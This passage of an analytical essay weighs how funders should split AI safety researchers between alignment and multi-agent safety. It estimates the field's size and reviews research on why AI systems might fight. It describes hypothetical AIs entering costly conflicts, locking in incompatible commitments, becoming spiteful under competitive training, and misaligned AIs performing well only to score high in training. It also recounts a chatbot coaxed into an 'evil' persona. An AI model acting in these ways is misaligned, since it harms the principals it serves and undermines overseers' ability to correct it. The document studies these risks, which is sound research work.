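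Minimax regret removes the need for one guess but depends more on another, the highest value m could take. If the funder thinks m could be as high as 1, meaning multi-agent work might matter as much as alignment, the rule's answer rises from 40 people to 150, however unlikely that value is.

Manski imagines a disease that kills everyone who goes untreated, with two possible treatments, only one of which works. Giving each treatment to half the population guarantees that half survive. Splitting a research budget offers no such guarantee, because everyone shares the same future. Manski acknowledges a similar limit for carbon emissions, where a government can vary its policy from firm to firm but all the emissions affect the same climate.

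In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact among the common mistakes in planning for AI. He is mainly criticising the fear of looking foolish when events make years of work obsolete, since becoming obsolete doesn't show that the work was a bad choice at the time. Manski's minimax regret criterion is a different, technical idea, but part of Ord's objection applies to it too, because a funder who uses it ignores any evidence they have about whether there will be one powerful AI or many. The rule is more attractive to someone who can't say whether the probability of a single powerful AI is 10% or 90%.

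### Worldview diversification

Karnofsky's approach was to put significant resources behind each worldview he found highly plausible, where a worldview is a set of very debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. He compared ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If 1 unit of money does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview but 10 units do only 2, putting all 10 units into the best worldview yields 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while putting 1 unit into each yields 5 + 9 = 14. Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. He also thought the approach made no sense for an individual giving $100,000 a year.

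He gave another argument for splitting, but it has less force here. People with different values, bargaining before they knew who would be rich, might agree that whoever became rich should spend some of the money on everyone's priorities. Disagreement over whether there will be one powerful AI or many is mostly about facts, so such a bargain would have less conflict of values to settle.

In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018), Karnofsky proposed dividing capital into buckets for different worldviews, sized by how credible each worldview was, how much was at stake under it, and what fairness agreements its supporters might make. He didn't specify a formula, and he stressed that the division needn't be even. If credibility alone set the sizes, a funder with q = 0.6 would give 360 people to a multipolar bucket and 240 to a unipolar one. The unipolar bucket would put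 everyone into alignment. The multipolar bucket, acting alone, would put only one-sixth of its people, or 60, into multi-agent safety, because alignment also matters in a multipolar future. That is close to the 64 from expected value. If its managers took account of the 240 people already in alignment, they would choose 100. Buckets make it easy to mistake a 60% chance of a multipolar future for a reason to put 60% of researchers into multi-agent safety.

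### The value of waiting

A funder might prefer to wait until the number of powerful AIs is clearer. In the model, the answer is worth at most the equivalent of about 5% more researchers, or 31 people. That is the gain if the funder learns for certain whether the future will be multipolar and assigns all 600 people accordingly. If the field has ten years to do its work, leaving everyone idle for one of them would lose about twice that much. Keeping people working on alignment in the meantime would lose much less, provided that they could switch quickly later.

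It is doubtful that effort could be switched quickly once the outcome becomes clear. Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive probably won't resolve until events are under way, when only blunt responses will still be possible. The same could easily be true of whether there will be one powerful AI or many, since a close race can end suddenly. Ord lists founding a research field, completing a PhD and training students among the activities that take years to produce benefits. In earlier work for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Ord argued that setting a direction, improving skills and building up a field are most valuable early. A funder who waits until there are many powerful AIs before supporting research on that future will find few people to hire.

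The opposite worry is that a slow project will finish too late. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an impact and sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time. So the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, which is a modest loss if it was several times better than the alternatives. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* would emphasise short timelines more, giving a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years and arguing that work aimed at short timelines has more influence and remains useful if AI comes later. At 50%, a five-year programme in multi-agent safety would have to be about twice as good as a quick project to be worth starting.

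Cook and Corlouer modelled the timing of AI safety spending as a whole. They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, when funders were spending at most 3%. They also modelled a "fire alarm", a warning that AI is about to arrive. Getting six months' notice and spending 10% of the money in that time raised the value of the outcome by 36%. Even with a possible warning, faster spending beforehand was still optimal, which counts against saving everything for the last minute.

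Some of the missing information comes only from doing the research. In Manski's school example, the district learns each year how the first pupils on the new programme have done, and the share of pupils who should get it rises from 32.5% to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. A group of 20 multi-agent researchers could similarly show whether their field has solvable problems, which would improve the estimate of m. Waiting for news about the race between laboratories improves only the estimate of q.

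### If the inputs are guesses

The main objection to the model is that nobody knows the right values for its inputs. Karnofsky made this objection to expected-value calculations in general, calling most of their parameters "very poorly grounded". A figure such as 10.7% is calculated from three guesses, although its precision makes it look like a measurement.

A funder has to choose a split even when the inputs are guesses, and the model shows which guesses would change it. The probability of a multipolar future, q, matters less than the amount of argument about it suggests. Planning for q = 0.6 when the right figure is 0.3 is only as bad as losing nine or ten of the 600 people. The opposite mistake is equivalent to losing about eleven. With logarithmic returns and m = 0.2, ten people working on multipolar futures are too few for any q above 8.5%.

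The weight m has a wider plausible range. With q fixed at 0.6, the best number of people in multi-agent safety is 7 if m is 0.02 and 225 if m is 1. The shape of the returns curve matters at least as much. Under Karnofsky's guess about returns, the next person should go into multi-agent safety only if q is above 29%, and under square-root returns only if q is above 65%. So q becomes important if returns fall slowly, and two funders who disagree only about the curve could make opposite decisions.

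Guesses can also interact in ways that are hard to foresee. Cook and Corlouer found that whether funders should spend faster or slower when safety is hard depends on when AI is likely to arrive. If it was likely to arrive around 2030, the best spending rate was 35% a year if safety was hard and 25% if it was easy. If it was likely to arrive around 2050, the best rate was about 5% if safety was hard and about 15% if it was easy.

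Even with better inputs, the model couldn't represent how progress in one kind of work might make the other more or less useful, because it adds their values. A funder who wanted to improve the estimate could start with m, by asking researchers in both fields what they would do with ten more people and having outsiders compare the answers.

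## How neglected is multi-agent safety?

Published estimates of how many people work full time on multi-agent safety range from 11 to an upper limit of 50, compared with at least 600 in technical AI safety as a whole. None of the estimates is very good, because they disagree about what counts as multi-agent work and leave out most of the relevant research in universities and companies.

### Counting by organisation

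The most detailed head count, from September 2025, lists 70 technical AI safety organisations with the equivalent of 645 full-time workers. The equivalent of another 489 work on governance, policy and advocacy. An earlier count put the technical field at about 300 in 2022, and the long-run growth rate is about 21% a year. At that rate, the technical field would have nearly 800 by December 2026.

Each organisation is counted in only one category. "Multi-agent alignment" has 11 full-time equivalents (FTEs), or 1.7% of the total. Of these, 8 are in computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's research group and 3 are at the start-up Softmax. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, has 122 FTEs.

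The total of 645 FTEs is a little too high. It includes 25 FTEs at groups that have closed and two entries for Apart Research, which runs AI safety research programmes, one with 10 FTEs and one with 40. Removing the closed groups and the smaller Apart entry raises the multi-agent share only to 1.8%.

Assigning each organisation to a single category matters more. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, for example, whatever each person does, and anyone who studies interacting agents at a general-purpose organisation isn't counted as doing so. Some borderline groups are also counted elsewhere or not at all. The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS), with 5 FTEs, is under "interdisciplinary". The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, is on the non-technical list with another 5. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds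 research on cooperation among AI systems, is on neither list.

Adding ACS and the Center on Long-Term Risk brings the number to 21. Adding guesses of 5 for the Cooperative AI Foundation and 10 for staff at the large laboratories brings it to 36, or 5.5% of a slightly larger total. This generous recount triples the share, but the share is still small.

Commenters objected to counting by organisation at all. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that the method counts people at AI safety organisations and so misses plenty of safety research done at places that don't use the label. The researcher's own centre was listed with 10 FTEs but should have had about 18, and many Chinese groups were missing. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said the figure for that centre was too high, because only perhaps a quarter of the 25 FTEs listed worked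 on risks from very advanced AI.

If the count misses the same fraction of people in every area, the 1.7% share is still correct. It is too low only if multi-agent researchers are more likely than others to work outside self-described safety organisations. They probably are, because computer scientists and economists studied interacting agents long before AI safety was a field.

### Counting by research agenda

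Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the work by research agenda instead, and guesses the number of FTEs for most of its roughly 70 agendas. Two agendas directly address interactions among AI systems. The theoretical one uses game theory and related fields to predict how groups of AI agents will behave, and has about 10 FTEs. The practical one builds tools for designing, testing and auditing settings with many agents, and has 10 to 15.

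The sum of 20 to 25 is probably too high because the review can list a person under several agendas, as noted on its *Methodology* page. At least five researchers, including Conitzer, appear under both of these agendas.

Both agendas belong to a section called "multi-agent first", which was new in 2025 and has 40 to 65 FTEs altogether. That total would overstate the work on multi-agent safety, because much of the rest of the section is about whose values an AI system should serve or how it should fit into human institutions. Those questions arise even for a single system that answers to a whole city.

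The available guesses for each agenda add up to about 1,100 people at the low ends of the ranges and 2,900 at the high ends, again with some people counted more than once. The two multi-agent agendas make up 1.8% of the low total and 0.9% of the high total, which is close to the share from counting organisations, although the method is quite different. Both totals leave out the laboratories' post-training teams, which adjust a model's behaviour after its main training. Arb Research put these teams at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". If they count as alignment researchers, the multi-agent share falls to about 1%.

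Publications give a slightly higher figure. The two agendas account for 24 of the review's roughly 800 links to papers and posts, or 3%.

These are quick guesses by reviewers who spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They put AI control, research on getting useful work safely out of models that may be misaligned, at 5 to 50 FTEs. The company AE Studio complained in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that three of its outputs appeared under invented titles. The review also stops at the end of November 2025, so it omits any growth during 2026.

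### A guess of fifty and a count of six

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect that "no more than fifty people" in the world study emergent multi-agent failures full time. These failures arise from interaction without anyone designing them. In an early case in 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot picked up those posts in later conversations, and the persona became easier to bring out.

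Trout and colleagues don't explain where fifty comes from. It is an upper bound, so it is consistent with both 11 and 25. It also covers a narrower topic than multi-agent safety, excluding deliberate conflict between systems whose owners want them to fight. The long author list includes people from insurers, universities and AI laboratories, but being listed doesn't imply agreement with every claim, so the list adds less weight than it might seem to. The lead author works for a company that sells insurance for AI agents, and the paper urges insurers to fund this research. Fifty could still be right, but it is only an informed impression.

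A much smaller number comes from *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). They collected 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics published up to July 2025, and found 163 that engaged seriously with the other field or combined the two fields' concerns. An AI model then sorted the contents of those 163 into 15 themes. The rarest theme, that making each AI system safe doesn't make a group of them safe, appeared in six papers. About three-quarters discussed what evidence should support a claim of safety.

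The six papers are evidence of a gap between two communities, not a count of all the papers on multi-agent safety. Safety researchers worry that interacting agents will produce bad outcomes, ethics researchers worry that agents built from the same parts will fail in the same way, and very few people connect the two worries. Most papers on multi-agent safety would never have entered the set of 163, because a technical paper on collusion between trading programs, for example, has no need to discuss AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list collusion among the topics that AI safety papers cover and AI ethics papers mostly don't. They also had no independent human check on the model's sorting into themes.

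### Money

Funding is harder to compare than staffing. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed publicly announced funding for 2023–4 by agenda, including $6.4 million for Redwood Research's work on AI control and over $10 million for guaranteed-safe AI, which aims to attach formal proofs of safety to an AI system's actions. Some theoretical agendas had very little, and one with three researchers had $123,000. The 2025 edition omitted the figures. For the two multi-agent agendas, Arb Research named funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, but gave no amounts.

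There seems to be no public total for spending on multi-agent safety, but Redwood's figures allow a rough estimate. The 2024 review counted nine full-time equivalents on Redwood's control work. If the $6.4 million covered two years, that is about $355,000 per person per year. At the same rate, 11 people in multi-agent safety would cost $3.9 million a year and 50 would cost $18 million. Research that needs a lot of computing costs more per person than theory does, so the true figures could be much higher or lower.

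Funding calls are another clue to how neglected the field is. Open Philanthropy (2025), since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed about twenty research areas in a request for technical safety proposals. Only one, on reasoning hidden in a model's intermediate steps or in messages between models, mentions communication among AI systems. Applicants with a multi-agent project would have had to present it as something else or look for another funder.

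### Critch's scores

Head counts treat all multi-agent research alike, and some of it may be far more neglected than the rest. In 2020 Critch scored ten areas of AI research to help researchers choose between them. Each got a mark out of ten for how much it helps to prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad, and further marks for how neglected it was in 2015, was in 2020 and would be in 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Here they are in order of expected neglect in 2030:

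| Area | What researchers study | Helpfulness | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Basic theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for making group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
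| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended damage while doing a task | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Making AI reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Preventing unfair decisions by AI systems | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Coping with unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
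| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several agents together by trial and error | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Learning what people want | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a 2 for helpfulness and expected its neglect to fall to zero, although the field sounds central to multi-agent safety. He thought its most likely use was to help companies run fleets of fast-interacting machines that might endanger people. He saw the most promise in projects that get separately trained agents to cooperate in a competitive setting. He expected the area to grow regardless, because agents that train against one another keep creating harder problems for each other.

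Accountability also concerns many people and many AI systems, and Critch rated its helpfulness 8 out of 10. He argued that a drug company needs authorisation to work with dangerous viruses and has to admit outside auditors, while an AI company could build something comparably dangerous in private under its own rules. He expected technical work on accountability to remain fairly neglected, with a neglect score of 5 out of 10 in 2030.

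So two people could both move into "multi-agent work" and, by these scores, do very different amounts of good.

Critch's forecasts have four years left to run, but some can already be roughly checked, and the two on interpretability and agent foundations look decent so far. Critch predicted that interpretability would become crowded, and it has, with 122 of the 645 FTEs in the September 2025 count. Critch also predicted that agent foundations would stay neglected. Critch credited about half the world's progress in that field to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose agent foundations group closed in 2024, and the remaining specialist groups in the count have 8 FTEs between them.

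The forecast for multi-agent reinforcement learning is probably right about the technology. Trout and colleagues put the number of AI agents in use in the millions, and companies have good reason to train them to work together. But that doesn't mean research on the dangers is no longer neglected. Critch doubted that the field would become more "civic-minded" as it grew, and the head counts, at most a few dozen people, support his doubt. It would be a misreading to cite his forecast of zero as a reason not to fund multi-agent safety.

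Accountability has moved in the direction he expected, possibly faster. In 2020 he wrote that there were virtually no public rules on the dangerous systems a company might develop in its laboratory. By the end of 2025, Arb Research listed legal obligations for all five large Western laboratories it profiled, under California's SB 53 and in most cases a European code of practice. Trout and colleagues compare four AI risk standards, all first issued since 2023, three of which let an outside auditor certify a company. The academic literature is also large. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency had published 942 papers by July 2025, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, although a great many are about bias and have little to do with holding an AI laboratory to account.

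Official guidance also covers both subjects. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, built around ten principles, including "auditability" and "multi-agent stability". This is weak evidence about research effort, since a report can list a principle that hardly anyone is working on.

### Work that the counts leave out

The counts miss nearly all academic research on multi-agent systems, auctions, bargaining and the design of institutions. For example, the September 2025 count doesn't include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a project in which they are applying mechanism design (the theory of how to write rules that give people good incentives) to the alignment and control of advanced AI. If many economists and computer scientists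 are doing similar work, multi-agent safety is much bigger than the counts show.

How much bigger the field is depends on how relevant the typical academic project is to safety. Suppose 1,000 academics work on interacting agents and each devotes a twentieth of their effort to problems that matter for safety. That would add 50 FTEs to the 11, more than quintupling the field. A twentieth may be too low for work on bargaining between agents and too high for work on robot football. Critch's low score for multi-agent reinforcement learning suggests he would choose a small fraction.

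Any adjustment for uncounted researchers has to apply to the rest of alignment too. The counts also miss a lot of university research on robustness and interpretability, and the laboratories' post-training teams alone would add 500 people to single-agent alignment. With 61 people against 1,134 in everything else, multi-agent safety would be 5% of the total. Academic research is a good reason to doubt the figure of 11, but a weaker reason to doubt that multi-agent safety is small relative to alignment.

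Companies are the other big omission. Their engineers already have reason to stop a team of agents from duplicating work or passing errors along, which is part of multi-agent safety. That part is probably also the easiest to justify to a foundation, because the failures are visible and frequent.

Companies have less commercial reason to prevent harm that falls on somebody else. The owners of the two petrol stations, for example, profit from their programs' collusion. Commercial motives are also weak for failures that cross company boundaries, which Trout and colleagues describe as a public-goods problem. Everyone would benefit from knowing how a bank's agents might set off a chain reaction among other banks' agents, but no single bank gains enough to pay for the research. Existing protections, such as limits on how often a program can call a model, were designed to keep one organisation's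 service running, not to contain trouble in a network of thousands of organisations. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, doesn't verify the identity of agents from different organisations that meet on the open web.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to fill this gap, as fire insurers did in 1894 when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. Insurers might do so, since one failure that hit thousands of policyholders at once would be very expensive for them. For now, they mostly exclude such losses or cap payouts. The neglected problems are therefore likely to be harm to third parties and failures that spread between organisations. Coordination within one company's team of agents needs much less outside funding.

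### When is eleven people enough?

Under the earlier logarithmic model, staffing should be proportional to each field's weight, with multi-agent work discounted by the probability that it will be needed. In the September 2025 count, multi-agent safety had 11 FTEs and alignment had 634, a ratio of 1.7%. That split is right only if multi-agent work, after the discount, matters about 1.7% as much as alignment.

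If the chance of a multipolar future is 60%, the discount can be undone by dividing by 0.6. Multi-agent work would then have to matter 2.9% as much as alignment in the futures where it is needed. The larger estimates of the field need larger weights to justify them:

| People in multi-agent safety, against 634 others | Break-even weight after the discount | Weight in a multipolar future, if its chance is 60% | Weight in a multipolar future, if its chance is 30% |
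|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (September 2025 count) | 1.7% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 25 (top of Arb Research's range) | 3.9% | 6.6% | 13% |
| 36 (recount with borderline groups) | 5.7% | 9.5% | 19% |
| 50 (Trout and colleagues' ceiling) | 7.9% | 13% | 26% |

Anyone who thinks multi-agent work is more important, relative to alignment, than the figure in the relevant cell should want the field to grow. With 11 people in the field, that threshold is low. To think 11 is enough, a person would have to believe that even in a world full of competing AIs, collusion, conflict and cascading failures among AI systems are together about a thirtieth as important as alignment.

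If multi-agent safety already has 50 people, the next person's advantage from joining it falls from roughly sevenfold to 1.5 times, using the 20% weight and 60% chance of a multipolar future from the earlier worked example. At a 30% chance, a field of 50 would already be too large. The disagreement over the field's size therefore matters about as much as a large disagreement over the odds of a multipolar future, and a better census could settle it with a few months' work.

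The 634 also include about 100 people who test models for dangerous abilities rather than work on alignment. Leaving them out raises the break-even weight for 11 people from 1.7% to 2.1%. The assumption about returns makes a much bigger difference. If the value of research grows with the square root of effort, the break-even weight is the square root of the staffing ratio, or 13% for 11 people. Multi-agent work would then have to matter 22% as much as alignment in a multipolar future before a twelfth person would add more value there than in alignment.

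## If alignment is solved for one AI, what is left for multi-agent research to do?

Multi-agent safety could be a small field for a good reason. If AI systems that serve their principals faithfully would also avoid conflict with one another, alignment researchers are already doing most of the work, and even eleven specialists may be too many. But a large problem would remain after alignment is solved if faithful systems could still ruin one another's principals.

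Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni examined this in a sequence of three posts, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in 2022. They argue that technical work on AI conflict makes a difference only if both of these conditions hold:

- Capable AIs would not always avoid costly conflict by themselves.
- Intent alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary for preventing it.

Conflict researchers would still have work to do if intent alignment isn't enough to stop AIs from fighting, or if they could make AIs less inclined to fight even when alignment has failed.

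The sequence concerns conflict that none of the principals would approve of after careful reflection. If two governments knowingly send their AIs to war, the problem is what the governments want, and technical research won't fix that.

### Why capable AIs might still fight

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly if every AI involved would have preferred some other outcome. Such conflicts look irrational, because the two sides could agree to the likely outcome of a war without fighting it. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong predicted that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war, because they would agree on their chances of winning and divide the resources in that proportion. Clifton explains how such an agreement can fail, building on Fearon's 1995 work on why rational states fight.

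One cause is private information. Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of computing power, and each would lose 10 units by fighting. The first AI thinks its rival is 80% likely to be weak and certain to lose, and 20% likely to be strong and certain to win. A strong rival won't settle for less than 90, since it could get that much by fighting. The first AI could offer 90 and keep 10 for certain. Or it could demand everything. A weak rival would give up all 100, but a strong one would fight and win, leaving the first AI with −10. Demanding everything therefore yields 78 on average, so the first AI does that and accepts a 20% chance of war. If it could see that the rival was strong, it would offer slightly more than 90, and both would do better than by fighting.

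A strong rival would like to prove its strength, but doing so might reveal secret technology. DiGiovanni and Clifton study software agents that can disclose information on condition that the other side commits to an agreement, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. The rival could reveal its strength and its technology in return for a binding promise not to exploit the technology. The two sides could then settle the dispute by a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning a war.

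The lottery works only if the loser honours the result. An AI that can't bind itself in advance has no reason to accept a loss and may fight anyway. The same inability to commit can also start a war between a declining power and a rising one. An AI whose rival is about to open a much larger data centre might attack now, because the rival can't credibly promise not to use its future advantage.

Binding promises can also cause fights. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out, and the demands add up to 120%. Each AI could promise to back down if the demands clash, but it may fear that a rival who knew this would demand more. Getting better at making binding promises doesn't remove this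 coordination failure.

The last cause is a taste for conflict. A purely spiteful AI wants whatever its rival doesn't, so no deal can satisfy both. Clifton thinks such extreme spite is unlikely but expects milder versions to make the other problems worse. In the dispute over computing power, suppose both sides knew their chances of winning and each would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever won. Both would then prefer any split within a 20-unit range to war. If each counted a unit lost by the other as half a unit gained, the range would shrink to about 7 units. If each counted it as a full unit gained, the range would disappear.

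Clifton accepts that AIs may be far better than people at avoiding these traps. AIs could let rivals inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But an AI in a close race may not have time to build a more transparent successor. AIs may also be able to start a destructive war well before they can inspect one another's workings. The only way to find out how willing a very complex system is to fight may be to run simulations that need a lot of computing power. A commenter added that an AI that receives a copy of its rival also has to know the copy is genuine.

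The timing arguments are the strongest of these because they require only that AIs become dangerous before they become trustworthy negotiators, whereas the complexity argument applies mainly to civilisations in the far future.

### Aligned AIs that bargain badly

An aligned AI should ask its principal before doing anything as drastic as starting a war. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni therefore think two things have to go wrong before aligned AIs fight a war that nobody would endorse. First, an AI must lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what its principal wants from a bargain. Second, consultation must fail to catch the mistake.

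Consulting the principal could fail because the principal understands bargaining no better than the AI does. Suppose two governments each have an aligned AI to negotiate over the resources of space. Each AI points out that whoever commits first usually gets more, each government approves, and both AIs irrevocably commit to demanding 60%. The demands are incompatible, even though both AIs asked permission and did as they were told. The AIs could also have unintentionally changed their principals' preferences during the consultation, in which case approval is weak evidence that the principals would approve on reflection.

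A war could also kill the people the AI is supposed to consult. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war then wiped out humanity, the AI could never change its values, even to make later conflicts less destructive. He suggests a narrow exception for such changes when nobody is left to consult.

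Whether these count as failures of alignment is partly a matter of definition. An intent-aligned AI can still bargain badly, but some people would call that a failure of alignment because a wiser AI would have warned its principal. For a funder, the definition matters less than whether anyone in alignment is working on the problem.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) prove in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* that a group of perfectly obedient and competent AIs can still serve the people they act for badly. In their model, each person, or principal, delegates to one AI. Control is how well each AI serves its own principal, and cooperation is how well the AIs work together. In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. If both take the motorway, congestion cuts its value to 3. If both take the beach road, it is worth nothing. Each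 car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so if the passengers want what their cars want, both get 3. They could average 4 by taking turns on the beach road.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose two AIs can each attack or hold back. Each principal gets 99 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, its principal gets 100 and the other gets 0. Each AI serves its principal best by attacking, whatever the other does, so both principals end up with 1. Sourbut and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst outcomes. In games with many possible actions, a loss this large can occur even if the AIs have almost the same goals.

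These results show that alignment doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but not how often aligned AIs would face such a game, because the AIs' ability to cooperate is fixed in the model. As Sourbut and colleagues point out, AIs that were better at cooperating would have turned the game into a different one. So the proof supports the claim that alignment is insufficient only if there is also some reason to expect capable AIs to be poor at cooperation.

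*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues more broadly that people want conflicting things, so AIs that serve them faithfully will inherit their conflicts and act on them too quickly for human institutions to keep up. It also argues that only a democratic process could settle these disputes, because no AI would have everyone's consent to do it. The point about speed is plausible, but people with conflicting aims usually reach a deal, and they often accept a mediator both sides trust. An AI might become such a mediator. Inherited conflicts become disastrous only if something also prevents a deal, such as private information or clashing commitments.

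### Making misaligned AIs less eager to fight

Alignment may fail, and a misaligned AI is hard to steer precisely. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think it might still be possible to influence something as broad as its attitude to conflict.

Suppose developers train two AI security systems side by side and keep whichever scores higher. If the first is scoring 60 and the second 65, the first can win by 58 to 55 if it can give up two points to make the second lose ten. Repeated selection would favour systems that like to harm their rivals, whatever their other goals. Developers could remove this pressure by scoring each system separately, even if they didn't know what those other goals were. Similarly, someone observing human evolution might have struggled to predict what people would value, but could have guessed from how they competed that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

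Developers would have to do this early. Once a misaligned AI understands that it is in training and behaves well just to get a high score, rewards may no longer change its goals.

The benefit also differs from that of alignment. A misaligned AI that isn't spiteful could still kill everyone. Clifton and his co-authors hope mainly to prevent outcomes worse than extinction, such as AIs causing suffering on a huge scale to carry out threats against each other. This work is therefore worth much more to people who give those outcomes a lot of weight.

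### The two directions since 2022

The sequence ends by recommending research to help people use aligned AIs to bargain, which might include a manual on which kinds of reasoning about commitments overseers should encourage or forbid. It also recommends research on how to train AIs without making them spiteful or inflexible. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni acknowledge that alignment research may still be a better way to reduce AI conflict, and recommend that "some portion" of the effort to prevent existential risk from AI go to this research.

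The Center on Long-Term Risk has pursued both. Its work on bargaining now focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents negotiate that leave every party at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. The first demands half the influence, while the second demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Under a safe Pareto improvement, both still make these demands, but they agree that if the talks fail they will compete for control without doomsday devices. In another version, an AI treats threats to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as threats to people, so that a blackmailer has no reason to threaten people.

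However, a milder penalty for failure makes it less risky to demand more, just as insurance can make drivers careless. A rival may therefore refuse to take part unless it is sure that its participation won't raise the other side's demands. DiGiovanni considers two tests. The first requires an AI to demand the same whether or not the rival takes part. The second requires it to demand only what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the rival would refuse. An AI that always demands 60%, but would have chosen 50% had it expected a refusal, passes the first test and fails the second. Which test is needed remains an open question.

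DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default. He argues for working on these improvements anyway because the stakes are very high, and early AIs or the people in charge of them might rule the improvements out by mistake. This case is more modest than the one in 2022, because the work would raise an already fairly high probability that AIs use them, mostly by preventing hasty commitments.

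Very few people do this work: about 2.5 full-time equivalents in 2026, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals*. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* named this shortage of staff as the bottleneck. Some of the theory is also under revision. Clifton's list of causes of conflict is organised around equilibria, situations where nobody could gain by changing strategy alone. According to the Center's *Research* page, one of its 2026 posts calls the assumption that agents play an equilibrium confused and an obstacle to progress.

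The other direction has moved closer to ordinary alignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) reported unpublished work on whether training AIs on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in general. It now studies "personas", or bundles of traits that tend to appear together in a language model. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* extends the concern from conflict to any motive for causing suffering, including sadism and punitiveness, arguing that if an AI is misaligned, it is better for it to be indifferent to people than malicious.

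A sadistic AI would be dangerous even if it had no rivals, and researchers can study AI personality one model at a time. This part of the 2022 programme no longer depends much on a multipolar future, and someone counting researchers in each field would probably classify it as single-agent alignment.

### Kosoy's atomic and social alignment

Vanessa Kosoy offered a different way to divide the problem in a comment on Critch's 2020 scores for research areas. Critch had argued that aligning one AI with one user wouldn't be enough to keep humanity safe, and that the field paid too much attention to it. Kosoy calls that kind of alignment "atomic" and contrasts it with "social" alignment, which means aligning all AI systems taken together with society as a whole. The outcome depends on whether each keeps pace with AI capability:

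- **Outcome A:** Atomic alignment falls behind. Powerful AI serves nobody, and the future contains almost nothing that people value.
- **Outcome B:** Atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment doesn't. AI serves a small minority, which gains absolute power, or factions go to war.
- **Outcome C:** Both keep up, and AI serves humanity as a whole.

Kosoy preferred C to B and B to A, though some versions of B could be worse than A. She was less convinced than Critch that social alignment should be the main focus. She wrote that the right focus depends on how fast each kind of alignment would progress by default, how hard each is, how much one relies on the other, and how bad B would be for people outside the elite.

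The kind of social alignment needed depends on how AI's power grows with investment. If returns rise steeply, the biggest project produces a single dominant AI (a singleton), and everyone else has little power. The singleton must then either answer to many people by design (multi-user alignment) or have very secure rules about who can control it. If returns are flat, ordinary people's personal AIs could together match those of companies and governments. Each AI could serve one person, so multi-user alignment would be unnecessary, but the AIs would have to coordinate well (multi-AI alignment). Kosoy thought capable AIs might coordinate well automatically, though there was no guarantee.

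In the middle case, there are many powerful AIs but far fewer than there are people. Kosoy expected a free market to lead to outcome B here, as companies and governments used their capital to gain power until nobody else mattered. The current situation looks most like this case, since a handful of companies lead a close race. Kosoy proposed regulation to spread access to AI, which is mostly a job for governments.

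Someone replying to Kosoy asked why a group that had gained power through AI would choose to use new techniques for sharing that power. The techniques can't force anyone to adopt them. They could still help if legislators wanted to require power-sharing and needed a workable design, or if the techniques made power-sharing possible before any group was dominant.

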